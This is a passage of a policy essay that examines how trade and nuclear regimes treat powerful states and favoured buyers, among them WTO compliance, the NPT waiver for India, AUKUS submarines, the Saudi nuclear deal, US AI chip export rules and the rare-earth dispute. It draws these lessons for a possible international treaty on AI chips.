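American officials make the broader accusation that China changes its regulations when it loses but leaves its state-led economy intact. In *U.S. Statements at the July 22, 2019, DSB Meeting* (2019), they said they would not accept harmful practices just because the WTO "does not provide an effective remedy". After the 2020 ruling on the American tariffs, they called the WTO "completely inadequate", according to AFP's *WTO 'completely inadequate' on China trade violations* (2020). In October 2026, a senior trade official said Beijing was targeting entire industries for global dominance, according to The Star's *US criticises China’s WTO compliance as industry groups mount complaints* (2026).

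The bank-card case supports part of this argument. Some Chinese measures also leave nothing in writing to challenge, as when officials reportedly told state-owned importers in 2020 to stop buying Australian coal. But China never clearly promised to abandon its economic model, so keeping it doesn't clearly break a promise. When China joined the WTO, it did promise to let markets set prices and state firms trade on commercial terms. By the early 2020s the United States had not brought a case under either promise, so it had not shown that the WTO couldn't enforce them.

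### Who complies, and why

Counting the laws a government has repealed can make compliance look better than it is, so several researchers have measured trade instead. In *On the Economic Success of GATT/WTO Dispute Settlement* (2004), Chad Bown studied disputes from 1973 to 1998 and found that the accused country's imports of the disputed goods grew more when the complaining country bought a large share of its exports, and so could hurt it by retaliating. That fits the difference between Canada and Antigua, although most of the disputes began under the older agreement, when a loser could still block a ruling.

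Later studies disagree about whether rulings increase trade. *What Is Litigation in the World Trade Organization Worth?* (Bechtel and Sattler, 2015) estimated that complainants' exports in the affected sector rose by about $10.5 billion in the three years after a panel ruling. Countries that joined the case as third parties gained about as much. *Do WTO Disputes Actually Increase Trade?* (Chaudoin, Kucik and Pelc, 2016) compared the accused country's imports of the disputed products with an estimate of what they would have been without the dispute, and found no clear increase on average.

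The two studies measure different things, since a complainant can take sales from other exporters without changing total imports. Governments also choose which cases to bring and which to settle, so the cases that reach a ruling are probably among the hardest. Neither study can show what would have happened if the same governments had faced no threat of retaliation.

Domestic politics also affects compliance. Lauren Peritz (2020), in *When Are International Institutions Effective?*, found that governments complied less often when more domestic actors, such as coalition partners or a second legislative chamber, could block a change in policy. The American backlog fits this pattern. In April 2026 the United States was reporting on four overdue rulings, and in two of them USTR said the administration would confer with Congress, as it had for more than twenty years. By contrast, Bush could lift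 the steel tariffs on his own authority.

Congress repealed the meat-labelling rules within two weeks of Canada and Mexico getting permission to retaliate, because American exporters who had nothing to do with meat stood to lose sales. Under a chip treaty, a country's own AI companies could similarly press their government to comply if a finding of tampering lost them foreign customers. They would have much less influence over a government that had secretly ordered the tampering for its armed forces.

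## Nuclear rules and their exemptions: the five weapon states, India and AUKUS

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* has had two sets of rules since it came into force in 1970, unlike the WTO, which has the same rules for the United States and Antigua even if the results differ. The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union (whose place Russia later took), the United Kingdom, France and China had done so, and no other country can join them. These five are also the permanent members of the UN Security Council.

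Under Article I, the five promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them. They may keep their own and build more. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and they accept IAEA inspections of all their nuclear material. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and, under Article VI, a promise of good-faith negotiations on disarmament.

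The treaty sets no deadline for those negotiations. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons, tried to enforce Article VI at the International Court of Justice. It filed claims against all nine nuclear-armed states, but only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's jurisdiction. The judges dismissed the British case in October 2016 because they found no legal dispute between the two governments before the claim. They split eight to eight, and the Court's president cast the deciding vote.

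The weapon states have partly kept their promise to disarm. The world's stock of warheads has fallen by more than four fifths since the mid-1980s. But Washington and Moscow made most of those cuts for their own reasons, and no other treaty member could have forced them to.

### Inspections by invitation

The five weapon states have all signed "voluntary offer" agreements, which let IAEA inspectors in, and additional protocols, which give them wider access, according to the Arms Control Association. Each government offers a list of civilian plants, and the IAEA selects some to inspect. The American agreement, signed in 1977, leaves out any plant with "direct national security significance", according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The United States can also take a plant off the list at any time. Britain can withdraw plants or material for national security reasons, according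 to *Voluntary Offer Agreement*, a summary by the British nuclear regulator, ONR.

The treaty allows weapon states to make bombs, so these inspections were never meant to catch them doing it. In the 1960s, countries such as West Germany and Japan worried that inspections would burden their nuclear industries but not their American competitors. The NRC says the United States accepted inspections to show that they cause no "economic disadvantage". Congress later approved the American additional protocol on the same basis, and the U.S. Code calls it "completely voluntary" (*22 USC 8101*). Some governments still accept extensive inspections. According to Hiroshima for Peace, Britain reports that all its enrichment and reprocessing has taken place under international inspection.

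Voluntary inspection would be close to useless in a chip treaty that limited the leading powers. The NPT doesn't limit how much uranium the five weapon states may enrich, so inspectors lose little by skipping their plants. If a treaty capped American and Chinese training runs, those two countries would need the most thorough inspections.

### The waiver for India

India tested its first nuclear device in 1974, seven years too late to count as a weapon state under the treaty, which it has never joined. The plutonium for the device came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which agrees export rules by consensus. The rules are not legally binding. Since 1992 they have included the condition that members sell reactors and fuel to a country outside the five only if the IAEA can inspect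 all of that country's nuclear material. India could not meet that condition without opening its weapons programme to inspectors.

In 2005 President George W. Bush and India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, agreed to get the rule changed. Bush wanted closer relations with India, partly as a counterweight to China, and both governments expected American companies to sell reactors there. On 6 September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the waiver, which let its members trade with the Indian civilian plants that inspectors could visit, regardless of what India did in its other plants.

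India made several promises in return, though some of them only repeated existing policy.

| India's promise | Before the 2005 deal | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Open civilian plants to inspectors | Four power reactors were open | By 2014 India had opened 14 of the 22 reactors in its plan |
| Accept an additional protocol | It had none | One came into force in 2014 |
| Keep its moratorium on nuclear tests | It had declared one in 1998 | It has not tested |
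| Follow the NSG's export rules | It had its own controls | It brought its control lists into line |
| Support a treaty to end production of bomb material | It already supported talks | Pakistan blocked the talks from 2009 |

The inspections were the main gain, but critics call India's protocol a weak version of the standard text, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026). The other eight reactors in the plan stayed closed to inspectors, and India could use them to make plutonium for weapons.

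Any of the NSG's 45 members could have stopped the waiver. At a first meeting in August 2008, Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland demanded tougher terms: an end to trade if India tested again, a ban on selling India enrichment and reprocessing technology, and regular reviews. The United States revised its draft and lobbied their governments at the highest level. On 5 September India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, publicly repeated the moratorium on testing. The next day the group adopted the text by consensus, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008). China had hesitated near the end but did not block it.

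The holdouts got very little in writing. Rediff's *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document* (2008) reports that the waiver incorporates Mukherjee's statement without mentioning what would happen after a test. Members must tell each other about their sales to India, and each keeps its own "national positions", so a government that wanted to stop trading after a test could do so alone. The campaign group WILPF, which opposed the deal, accused the United States of "strong-arm pressure" on the six. The outcome fits that account, and a small country finds it hard to veto a proposal that its most powerful partner wants passed.

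Pakistan asked for the same terms, and the United States refused. Pakistan then blocked talks in Geneva on a treaty to end the production of bomb material, arguing that the waiver would let India build up its stocks. India had too little domestic uranium for both power stations and weapons, so importing fuel would free more of the domestic supply for weapons.

China helped Pakistan without asking for a waiver. It had already built one reactor at Chashma and was building another when it agreed to build two more. It said an agreement made before it joined the NSG in 2004 covered them. Two much larger reactors near Karachi followed, and work on a fifth reactor at Chashma began in late 2024. The IAEA inspects these plants, but Pakistan's weapons sites remain closed to inspectors, so the sales appear to break the rule that the NSG had waived for India. The United States objected to China's reading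 of the rules, but the reactors went ahead. China has also blocked India's 2016 application to join the NSG, on the grounds that India is outside the NPT.

### Australia's submarines

In September 2021 Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced AUKUS, a defence partnership whose largest project is a fleet of eight nuclear-powered submarines for Australia. The boats will carry conventional weapons. Their reactors will run on uranium enriched to at least 93 per cent, which is also suitable for bombs, according to *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation to the IAEA's Comprehensive Safeguards* (Rauf, 2026). The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of such uranium as enough for one weapon.

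The NPT forbids Australia to have nuclear weapons but does not forbid other military uses of nuclear energy. When governments negotiated the IAEA's model inspection agreement in the early 1970s, Italy and the Netherlands were interested in nuclear-powered ships. No navy would let inspectors examine a submarine's reactor or follow it on patrol. Paragraph 14 of the model agreement, which is Article 14 in Australia's version, therefore lets a state remove nuclear material from ordinary inspection for a military use other than explosives. The procedure has several conditions:

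- The state tells the IAEA about the activity and promises not to use the material in weapons.
- The two sides agree on the period or circumstances in which ordinary inspections stop.
- The state keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the material outside inspection.
- Inspections resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

The IAEA has to give its agreement promptly. It can't demand classified details, and it has no power to approve or reject the military activity itself.

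No country has ever used the clause. The five weapon states and India have nuclear submarines, but none has accepted inspection of all its nuclear material, so none needed an exemption. Canada planned to buy nuclear submarines in 1987 but dropped the plan two years later. Brazil has worked on its own submarine for decades and is negotiating under a similar article. Rauf writes that its talks reportedly made more early progress than Australia's. But Australia expects its first boats from the United States in the early 2030s, probably before Brazil's is ready.

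China argues that two weapon states would be handing tonnes of bomb-grade uranium to a state that promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. It wants all IAEA members to negotiate the terms and keeps putting the subject on the agenda of the agency's board. China has an interest in obstructing submarines that might operate against its navy. But Rauf, who used to work on verification policy at the IAEA, is also concerned about the clause and calls it a "loophole".

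In September 2026 the British representative replied for all three partners (Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office, *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026*, 2026). She said that the NPT allows transfers of uranium at any enrichment level if they are not for weapons and follow the relevant inspection rules, and noted that the treaty's drafters had foreseen naval reactors. The partners have the better legal case, since a government that uses a clause in its inspection agreement isn't breaking that agreement. But the United States is doing something it used to oppose. A provision still in the U.S. Code lists, among American aims, opposing the use of "unsafeguarded nuclear fuels" for naval propulsion by non-weapon states.

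Australia is an unlikely place for someone to steal the fuel. The reactors will arrive as sealed units that never need refuelling, and Australia has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. Rauf asks whether a later government could reverse those promises. Brazil would be harder to check because it enriches uranium itself, so inspectors would have to follow the fuel from the enrichment plant to the submarine.

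Australia formally asked for talks on the arrangement in March 2023, according to the IAEA (2024). More than three years later, Australia and the agency were still discussing basic questions, such as which buildings count as part of the facility and how to account for the material that passes through it. *Agenda item 11* (2026), a statement by the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, reported in June that they had met again in Australia in March. By September they had still not reached agreement. The IAEA has some leverage, because the partners' treaty bars any transfer of nuclear material to Australia until the arrangement is in place, according to an earlier statement by the mission.

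The finished arrangement will go to the IAEA's board for "appropriate action", which leaves unclear whether the board must approve it. China could not block it there on its own.

A military clause in a chip treaty would be far more dangerous than the nuclear one. Uranium sealed inside a submarine's reactor is hard to use for anything else, but a chip withdrawn from inspection for air defence could be used to train an AI model the same day. Negotiators would also have to settle the details before anyone wanted to use the clause. The IAEA has had to work out the details for the AUKUS submarines after three powerful governments had announced them and begun spending money on them.

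### Israel and Saudi Arabia

Unlike India, Israel has no written exemption. It has never joined the NPT, and most governments and analysts believe it has had nuclear weapons since the late 1960s, but it neither confirms nor denies this. American presidents have accepted this silence since Richard Nixon and Golda Meir reached a private understanding in 1969. IAEA inspectors visit a small research centre at Soreq but not the reactor at Dimona, where Israel is thought to make its plutonium.

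Israel is not a member of the NPT, so it has broken no promise under the treaty and the IAEA has nothing to rule on. Arab states have instead applied political pressure through the agency's annual conference. In 2009 they won a resolution there, by 49 votes to 45, urging Israel to join the treaty and accept inspections. A similar resolution failed the following year after the United States lobbied against it. An unspoken exemption like this is hard to challenge and comes without conditions.

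Saudi Arabia, by contrast, belongs to the NPT and has accepted its basic inspections. On 24 August 2026 the Trump administration sent Congress a nuclear cooperation agreement that drops two conditions earlier American governments had sought. Saudi Arabia does not have to accept an additional protocol or give up enriching uranium. The Arms Control Association sets out the main terms:

- IAEA inspectors can visit sites where the two countries work together, usually with 24 hours' notice.
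- The agreement does not appear to require access to undeclared sites, which an additional protocol would provide.
- The two governments will spend two years studying enrichment. If they agree to go ahead, Saudi Arabia could enrich to 5 per cent, or to 20 per cent after a second study.

Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said in 2018 that his country would build a nuclear bomb as soon as possible if Iran did. The United States has never transferred enrichment technology to a state without nuclear weapons. In 2011 it helped persuade the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) to require buyers of this technology to have an additional protocol or a comparable regional arrangement.

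The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, nevertheless called the inspection terms of the planned US-Saudi nuclear deal "very satisfactory" (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections*). Nephew (2026), in *The Real U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is Better Than We Thought*, defends the deal more cautiously. He argues that the study must consider the risk of weapons spreading, that the United States has to consent at many stages, and that American law would keep enrichment secrets from the Saudis. He still worries about cheating and about the precedent.

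Congress can block the agreement only by passing a resolution against it, which the president can veto. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), published on 3 December, predicted that the agreement would come into force later that month. President Trump has said the agreement also depends on Saudi Arabia recognising Israel, although its text contains no such condition.

### Did the exemptions weaken the rules?

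On the day of the India waiver, the Arms Control Association's *Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2008) called it a "nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions" that would do harm for decades. *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2008) welcomed it as the end of India's "isolation from the nuclear mainstream". Eighteen years later, some evidence supports each view.

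The critics can cite the growth of both arsenals, from roughly 60 to 70 warheads each in 2008 to outside estimates of about 180 for India and 170 for Pakistan by 2025. But Pakistan's arsenal grew almost as much without a waiver, and Pakistan had started building new plutonium reactors before 2008. India's imported fuel may have helped its weapons programme, though nobody outside the government can say by how much. China also had its own reasons to build reactors in Pakistan, and the waiver mostly made it harder for the United States to object.

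The submarines are stronger evidence of imitation. Grossi warned in October 2021 that AUKUS could set a precedent, according to PINA's *IAEA chief* (2021). Four years later Trump announced that South Korea would build nuclear submarines in Philadelphia, as InDepthNews reported. South Korea had wanted such boats for many years, but by then it was much harder for Washington to refuse an ally on principle. South Korea's record might also have counted against it, because the IAEA's chief reported in 2004 that it had failed to declare experiments in enriching uranium and separating plutonium. The quantities were tiny, and the IAEA's board did not refer the case to the Security Council.

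The Saudi agreement's terms could spread even more directly. The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment in its 2009 agreement with the United States, but a clause lets it reopen the terms if a neighbour gets better ones. The Arms Control Association also expects Iran to resist an additional protocol that Washington did not demand from Saudi Arabia. These are predictions, and the UAE may decide against an enrichment plant.

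Defenders of the exemptions have good evidence against the larger fear that other countries would stop taking the treaty seriously. There are still nine nuclear-armed states, as there were in 2006. The number of countries with additional protocols has risen from fewer than 100 in 2008 to 144, although a few governments refuse them partly because the weapon states face lighter inspections. Since receiving its NSG waiver, India has not tested a nuclear weapon, and inspectors now visit reactors that were once closed to them. The NSG has not given any other country a similar waiver.

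None of this proves that the exemptions helped. India had stopped testing ten years before the waiver, and most countries without nuclear weapons have never tried to build them. American security guarantees have probably done more than the NSG's rules to keep Japan and South Korea from building them.

Nearly all the countries that gained from later exceptions had the backing of a powerful supplier. The United States backed Australia, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, and China backed Pakistan. Countries without such a supplier still face the original rules, so the critics' claim that each exemption weakens the rule for everyone is too broad.

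In 2008 the NSG exempted India by name. It could instead have set conditions that any country outside the treaty might meet, and ended trade automatically with any country that broke them. Washington and Beijing could still put pressure on a chip treaty that used general conditions, but a government asking for an exemption would have to show that it met those conditions.

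## AI chip export rules and favoured buyers

The United States already decides who may buy most advanced AI chips, although no treaty governs them yet. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses their export and also claims authority over many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Washington can exempt a chip buyer by itself, whereas the Nuclear Suppliers Group needed the consent of all its members to exempt India. The US government has changed which buyers it favours several times since January 2025.

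### The AI Diffusion Framework

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Framework on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* explains that the framework created a worldwide licence requirement for advanced AI chips, which also covered transfers within a country. Exceptions to the requirement divided countries into three tiers.

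| Tier | Who was in it | What buyers could get |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 18 allies, including Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom | No limit for companies with headquarters there or in the United States |
| Middle | Most other countries, including India, Israel, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) | About 50,000 chips per country from 2025 to 2027 |
| Bottom | Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia | Licences normally refused |

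The rule capped computing power rather than the number of chips. Each middle-tier country could import 790 million units of "total processing performance", equivalent to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A government that signed a security arrangement with Washington could double its cap. Small orders, which Export Compliance Daily says could be up to 26.9 million units, or roughly 1,700 H100s, did not count towards the cap. Only ten of the 18 allies listed by Export Compliance Daily belong to the European Union, so the other 17 EU members were in the middle tier.

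Data-centre companies could get past the caps by becoming "validated end users", which meant accepting security and reporting duties. A company from the United States or a top-tier country could apply once for permission to build almost anywhere outside the bottom tier. It had to keep at least 75 per cent of its AI computing power in the United States and the 18 allied countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any other single country. Companies from the middle tier could apply country by country, and each could install up to the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s per country by the end of 2027.

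BIS described the framework's aim as the "responsible diffusion" of AI, but the framework restricted only diffusion to other countries. Because export rules apply to what leaves the country, an American company could install as many chips as it liked in the United States and train any model on them. The framework would even have drawn chips to the United States, because it required validated American companies to keep at least half of their computing power there.

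The caps never took effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the framework and told enforcement officials to ignore it, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled innovation and insulted dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status", and it promised a replacement.

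### Deals with the Gulf states

On the day of that announcement, President Trump was in Riyadh, where Nvidia said it would sell 18,000 of its newest chips to Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company. Two days later, in Abu Dhabi, he and the UAE's president announced a data-centre campus that would eventually use five gigawatts of power. Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. A fifth would go to the Emirati company G42, and the rest to American companies building data centres there.

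Under the deal, the UAE would have received ten times as many chips in one year as its national cap had allowed over three years. This comparison somewhat overstates the increase, because validated American companies could also have built data centres in the UAE under the old framework. In return for the chips, the UAE made new promises to pay for data centres in the United States at least as large as those it was getting, and to tighten its own rules against passing chips on to others.

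The actual licences came more slowly and covered fewer chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, if they met security and reporting requirements. The agreements favoured the two governments as buyers but gave them no right to the chips. A year later American law still required a licence for exports to both countries, so Washington could slow or stop deliveries without breaking any general rule.

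### Licensed sales to China

China has also received exceptions, although it is the main target of the controls. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier US rules. Three months later it allowed them again, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales to China.

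In December 2025 Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for 25 per cent of the revenue. BIS began reviewing applications case by case in January 2026. An American laboratory had to test the chips first, the buyer had to show that it would keep them from military users, and a company's shipments to China could not exceed half of what it sold in the United States. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government collected its share as a tariff when the chips entered the United States on their way to China.

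The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff to approve these sales faster. But in July 2026 Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) notes that each company's American licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland.

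Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them and had no plans to resume, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She did not say why. China had already been refusing most deliveries, partly to build demand for its own chips, according to a Georgetown researcher cited in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

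A 25 per cent tariff on that quarter's sales would have brought in about $600 million. That is a small sum for the US government, but it still gives the government income from the buyers it is supposed to police. Chinese buyers lost access in April 2025 and regained it in July without BIS finding anything new about their conduct. A company that expects its supply to depend on the next summit has less reason to spend money on preventing tampering with its chips.

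### The November 2026 rule and the supply-chain pact

The broadest successor to the Diffusion Framework took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out its two main controls on buyers:

- Exporters need a licence for chips bound for data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parents in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, China included.
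- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will divert them. The rule excuses American-owned buyers, provided the exporter reports the sale.

The first control closes a large gap, because a Chinese company that could rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet did not need to smuggle one. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia chips that the United States does not allow into China, and quotes an export lawyer who thinks the training may have happened in data centres abroad. BIS (2026) describes the problem as one of data centres "in third countries". Jefferies, an investment bank, expected the new rules to cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-centre revenue the following year.

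The second control favours buyers by nationality. An American company can fill a data centre in Johor with chips after some paperwork, while a Malaysian company next door must apply for a licence and wait. US courts and officials can reach an American-owned data centre more easily, but American ownership doesn't prove that nobody inside will open an enclosure or rent the chips to the wrong customer.

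Enforcement is also uncertain. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats have asked for records on whether officials mishandled an investigation into suspected chip diversion involving Megaspeed, a company in Singapore. If officials were lenient with a suspect they had already identified, a stricter licensing rule would not fix that failure.

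On 15 November, the day BIS announced its new rule, the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, a pact to protect AI supply chains. The partners were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and the United Kingdom. The pact is part of Pax Silica, a looser American-led grouping that began in December 2025 and had grown to 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan by the following summer, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*.

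Singapore joined the pact on the day it learned that its companies would need licences for American chips. Qatar and the UAE also signed, and are still subject to licence requirements. Washington evidently does not regard membership as proof that a country's buyers are safe. That is sensible, but it means the partners gain little from signing.

The declaration promises to protect technology that could give hostile actors "significant military and intelligence advantages" (translated from 박, *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결*, 2026). It sets up five working groups on subjects from innovation policy to technology security. It imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). It also leaves open how governments will carry out their commitments and how anyone will judge the results, according to Bureaucracy Times'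 *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026).

Taiwan and the Netherlands, home to TSMC and ASML respectively, were not among the first ten signatories. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, expected the Netherlands, Germany and Sweden to sign the following week. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in China's Science and Technology Daily, called the signatories an "exclusive small circle". That is a fair description of the membership, but the signatories have not agreed on any penalties, so countries outside the group are not yet excluded from much.

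### Location checks in exported chips

Licences record a chip's intended destination, but some members of Congress also want to use the chip to check where it ended up, probably by timing its replies to known servers. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, introduced the Chip Security Act for this purpose in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a House version the same month.

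As introduced, the bill would give the Commerce Department six months to require a location check in every controlled AI chip before export. A company with an export licence would have to tell BIS promptly if it learned that a chip had gone to the wrong place or user. It would also have to report tampering, including any attempt to disable the check or fake its result. These requirements are close to the detection part of a regime for governed chips. The bill leaves punishment to existing export law, under which BIS can fine an offender up to twice the value of the sale or ban it from buying American goods.

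Neither chamber had passed the bill by the end of 2025. By then, Nvidia had built software that could estimate a chip's location from its communication delays, but customers could choose whether to use it. The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 had also recommended looking into location checks. Chinese officials saw such proposals as a reason to suspect hidden functions in the chips China was buying.

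The bill would not cover chips used inside the United States, because the duty applies only when somebody ships a chip to a foreign country or moves it within one. Nvidia might put the same feature in every chip to save money, but the bill would not require anyone to switch it on in the United States. This is a large gap, since Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers Epoch had tracked.

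The omission makes sense in a law against smuggling, since chips that stay in the United States have not been smuggled. A treaty between the United States and China could not have the same omission, because Chinese negotiators would want to know what American companies were training at home, and a location check would show only that the chips had not left the country.

### When a favoured buyer tampers

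The United States has eased chip export rules for some buyers because it trusted them, because they invested, or because it wanted something from their government. These motives can overlap, as when the UAE offered both money and security promises. Each would make a later finding of tampering awkward for a different reason.

The Diffusion Framework's top tier was based on trust, so if a buyer in that tier tampers with its chips, ending its exemption is easy to justify. But the exemption also makes tampering harder to detect, because a buyer who needs no licence files fewer of the reports and gets fewer of the visits that might have exposed it. BIS would also hesitate to demote all of Japan because of one company, though it could easily remove that company from a list of validated operators.

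An exemption granted in return for investment is harder to withdraw because both sides have already spent money on it. OpenAI and Oracle are partners in the first part of the Abu Dhabi campus. If G42 altered its chips and Washington cut off the whole site, American companies would lose capacity they were counting on, and the UAE could hold back its spending on data centres in the United States. Separate licences for each operator would help by letting BIS stop deliveries to G42 alone.

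Exemptions granted for diplomatic gain are probably the worst for enforcement, because the penalty becomes something to trade. The Chinese telecoms company ZTE is the best example. In 2017 it admitted illegally sending American equipment to Iran and agreed to penalties of $1.19 billion. BIS then found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees involved, and in April 2018 banned it from buying American parts for seven years. ZTE depended on those parts and had to stop its main operations within weeks.

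Xi Jinping asked Trump to intervene, and in May Trump announced that they were working to get ZTE "back into business, fast". The ban ended in July, after ZTE had paid another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and accepted American compliance monitors. This was still a heavy punishment, far heavier than anything the OPCW has imposed on Russia. But BIS had banned ZTE for seven years for breaking its word, and the ban lasted three months because the Chinese government could appeal to Trump during trade talks.

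ZTE's offence was selling forbidden equipment and lying about it, so a case of altered chips might go differently, but the risk of a political rescue would be the same. One protection would be to write into each licence, before delivery, that a confirmed finding of tampering suspends new chips, spare parts and software updates, regardless of why the buyer was favoured. A president could still lift the suspension, but only openly and after it had begun.

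### Does an exporter owe buyers equal treatment?

Defenders of the American approach can say that export control is national policy and that the United States owes no one equal treatment. It never promised Malaysia a supply of AI chips, and Malaysia gave up nothing to get one, whereas the NPT's non-nuclear members gave up weapons in return for promises. Buyers also differ in the danger they pose, so a rule that treated Norway and Russia alike would hardly be fair. A government that had to treat all buyers alike might also sell to none.

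This argument is a strong defence of a country's right to choose its customers, but it is weaker when the chips are not American exports in the ordinary sense. BIS applies its rules to some sales between two foreign companies because the factory used American tools or software, and those companies' governments had no vote on the rules. WTO members have also promised not to discriminate between other members when they restrict exports, although the treaty has a security exception. China complained to the WTO about the chip controls in December 2022, and the United States cited national security, as it has in other cases.

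The defence fails altogether if the United States wants to turn its export rules into an international regime. A licensed buyer can accept the terms or buy chips elsewhere, but a member of a chip treaty would have to admit inspectors, report its own large training runs and help punish others. It could reasonably ask for the same rules to apply to American data centres.

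## Rare earths against chips: mutual dependence as a check between the United States and China

No institution can easily punish the United States or China, but each government can withhold things the other needs. The United States and its allies control the most advanced chips and the machines that make them. China refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in strong magnets and in several materials that chip factories consume.

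In 2025 the United States and China each threatened the other's supplies, and both backed down within seven months. The dispute is the best available evidence on whether fear of losing supplies could stop a great power from tampering with governed chips.

### Who controls the supply chain

Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* attributes over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power to Nvidia, and much of the rest to Google and Amazon. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* reports that Nvidia shipped 65.5 per cent of new capacity in the last quarter of 2025. The same figures imply that China's Huawei shipped about 3 per cent.

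China's position in rare earths is even stronger. In 2024 it mined 60 per cent of the rare earths used in magnets and refined 91 per cent, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*. It also makes almost 95 per cent of permanent magnets, up from about half two decades ago, according to the IEA's *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks*.

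| Stage | Main suppliers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip design | Nvidia (United States) | About 65 per cent of late-2025 shipments |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | All |
| Leading-edge fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | Almost all |
| High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI processor | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Nearly all, with SK Hynix above half in mid-2025 |
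| Advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory | TSMC (Taiwan) | Most |
| Rare-earth refining | China | 91 per cent |
| Permanent magnets | China | Almost 95 per cent |

No country can make a frontier chip alone. Nvidia designs its processors in California, and TSMC prints them in Taiwan on Dutch machines that contain German mirrors and an American light source. TSMC began making Nvidia's newest chips in Arizona in 2025, but the first wafers had to go to Taiwan for packaging. The chips contain very little rare earth material, but the factories depend on it more. Lithography machines use strong rare-earth magnets to position the wafer, and yttrium coatings protect the chambers where other machines etch it.

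China can stop rare-earth exports with an order from one ministry. To cut off chips, the United States needs help from the Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean companies in the table, which answer first to their own governments. Washington can pressure these companies because they use American parts and software, but they would lose sales in any cut-off.

### From the April controls to Busan

In early April 2025 President Trump announced steep tariffs on imports from most of the world. On 4 April China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for many alloys and magnets containing them. Its *Announcement No.18 of 2025* (2025) covered exports to every country, including those outside the dispute.

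Exporters had to wait for licences, and shipments collapsed. The United States received 46 tonnes of Chinese magnets in May, 93 per cent less than a year earlier. Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week that month, Suzuki stopped making one of its models in Japan, and European parts suppliers shut production lines.

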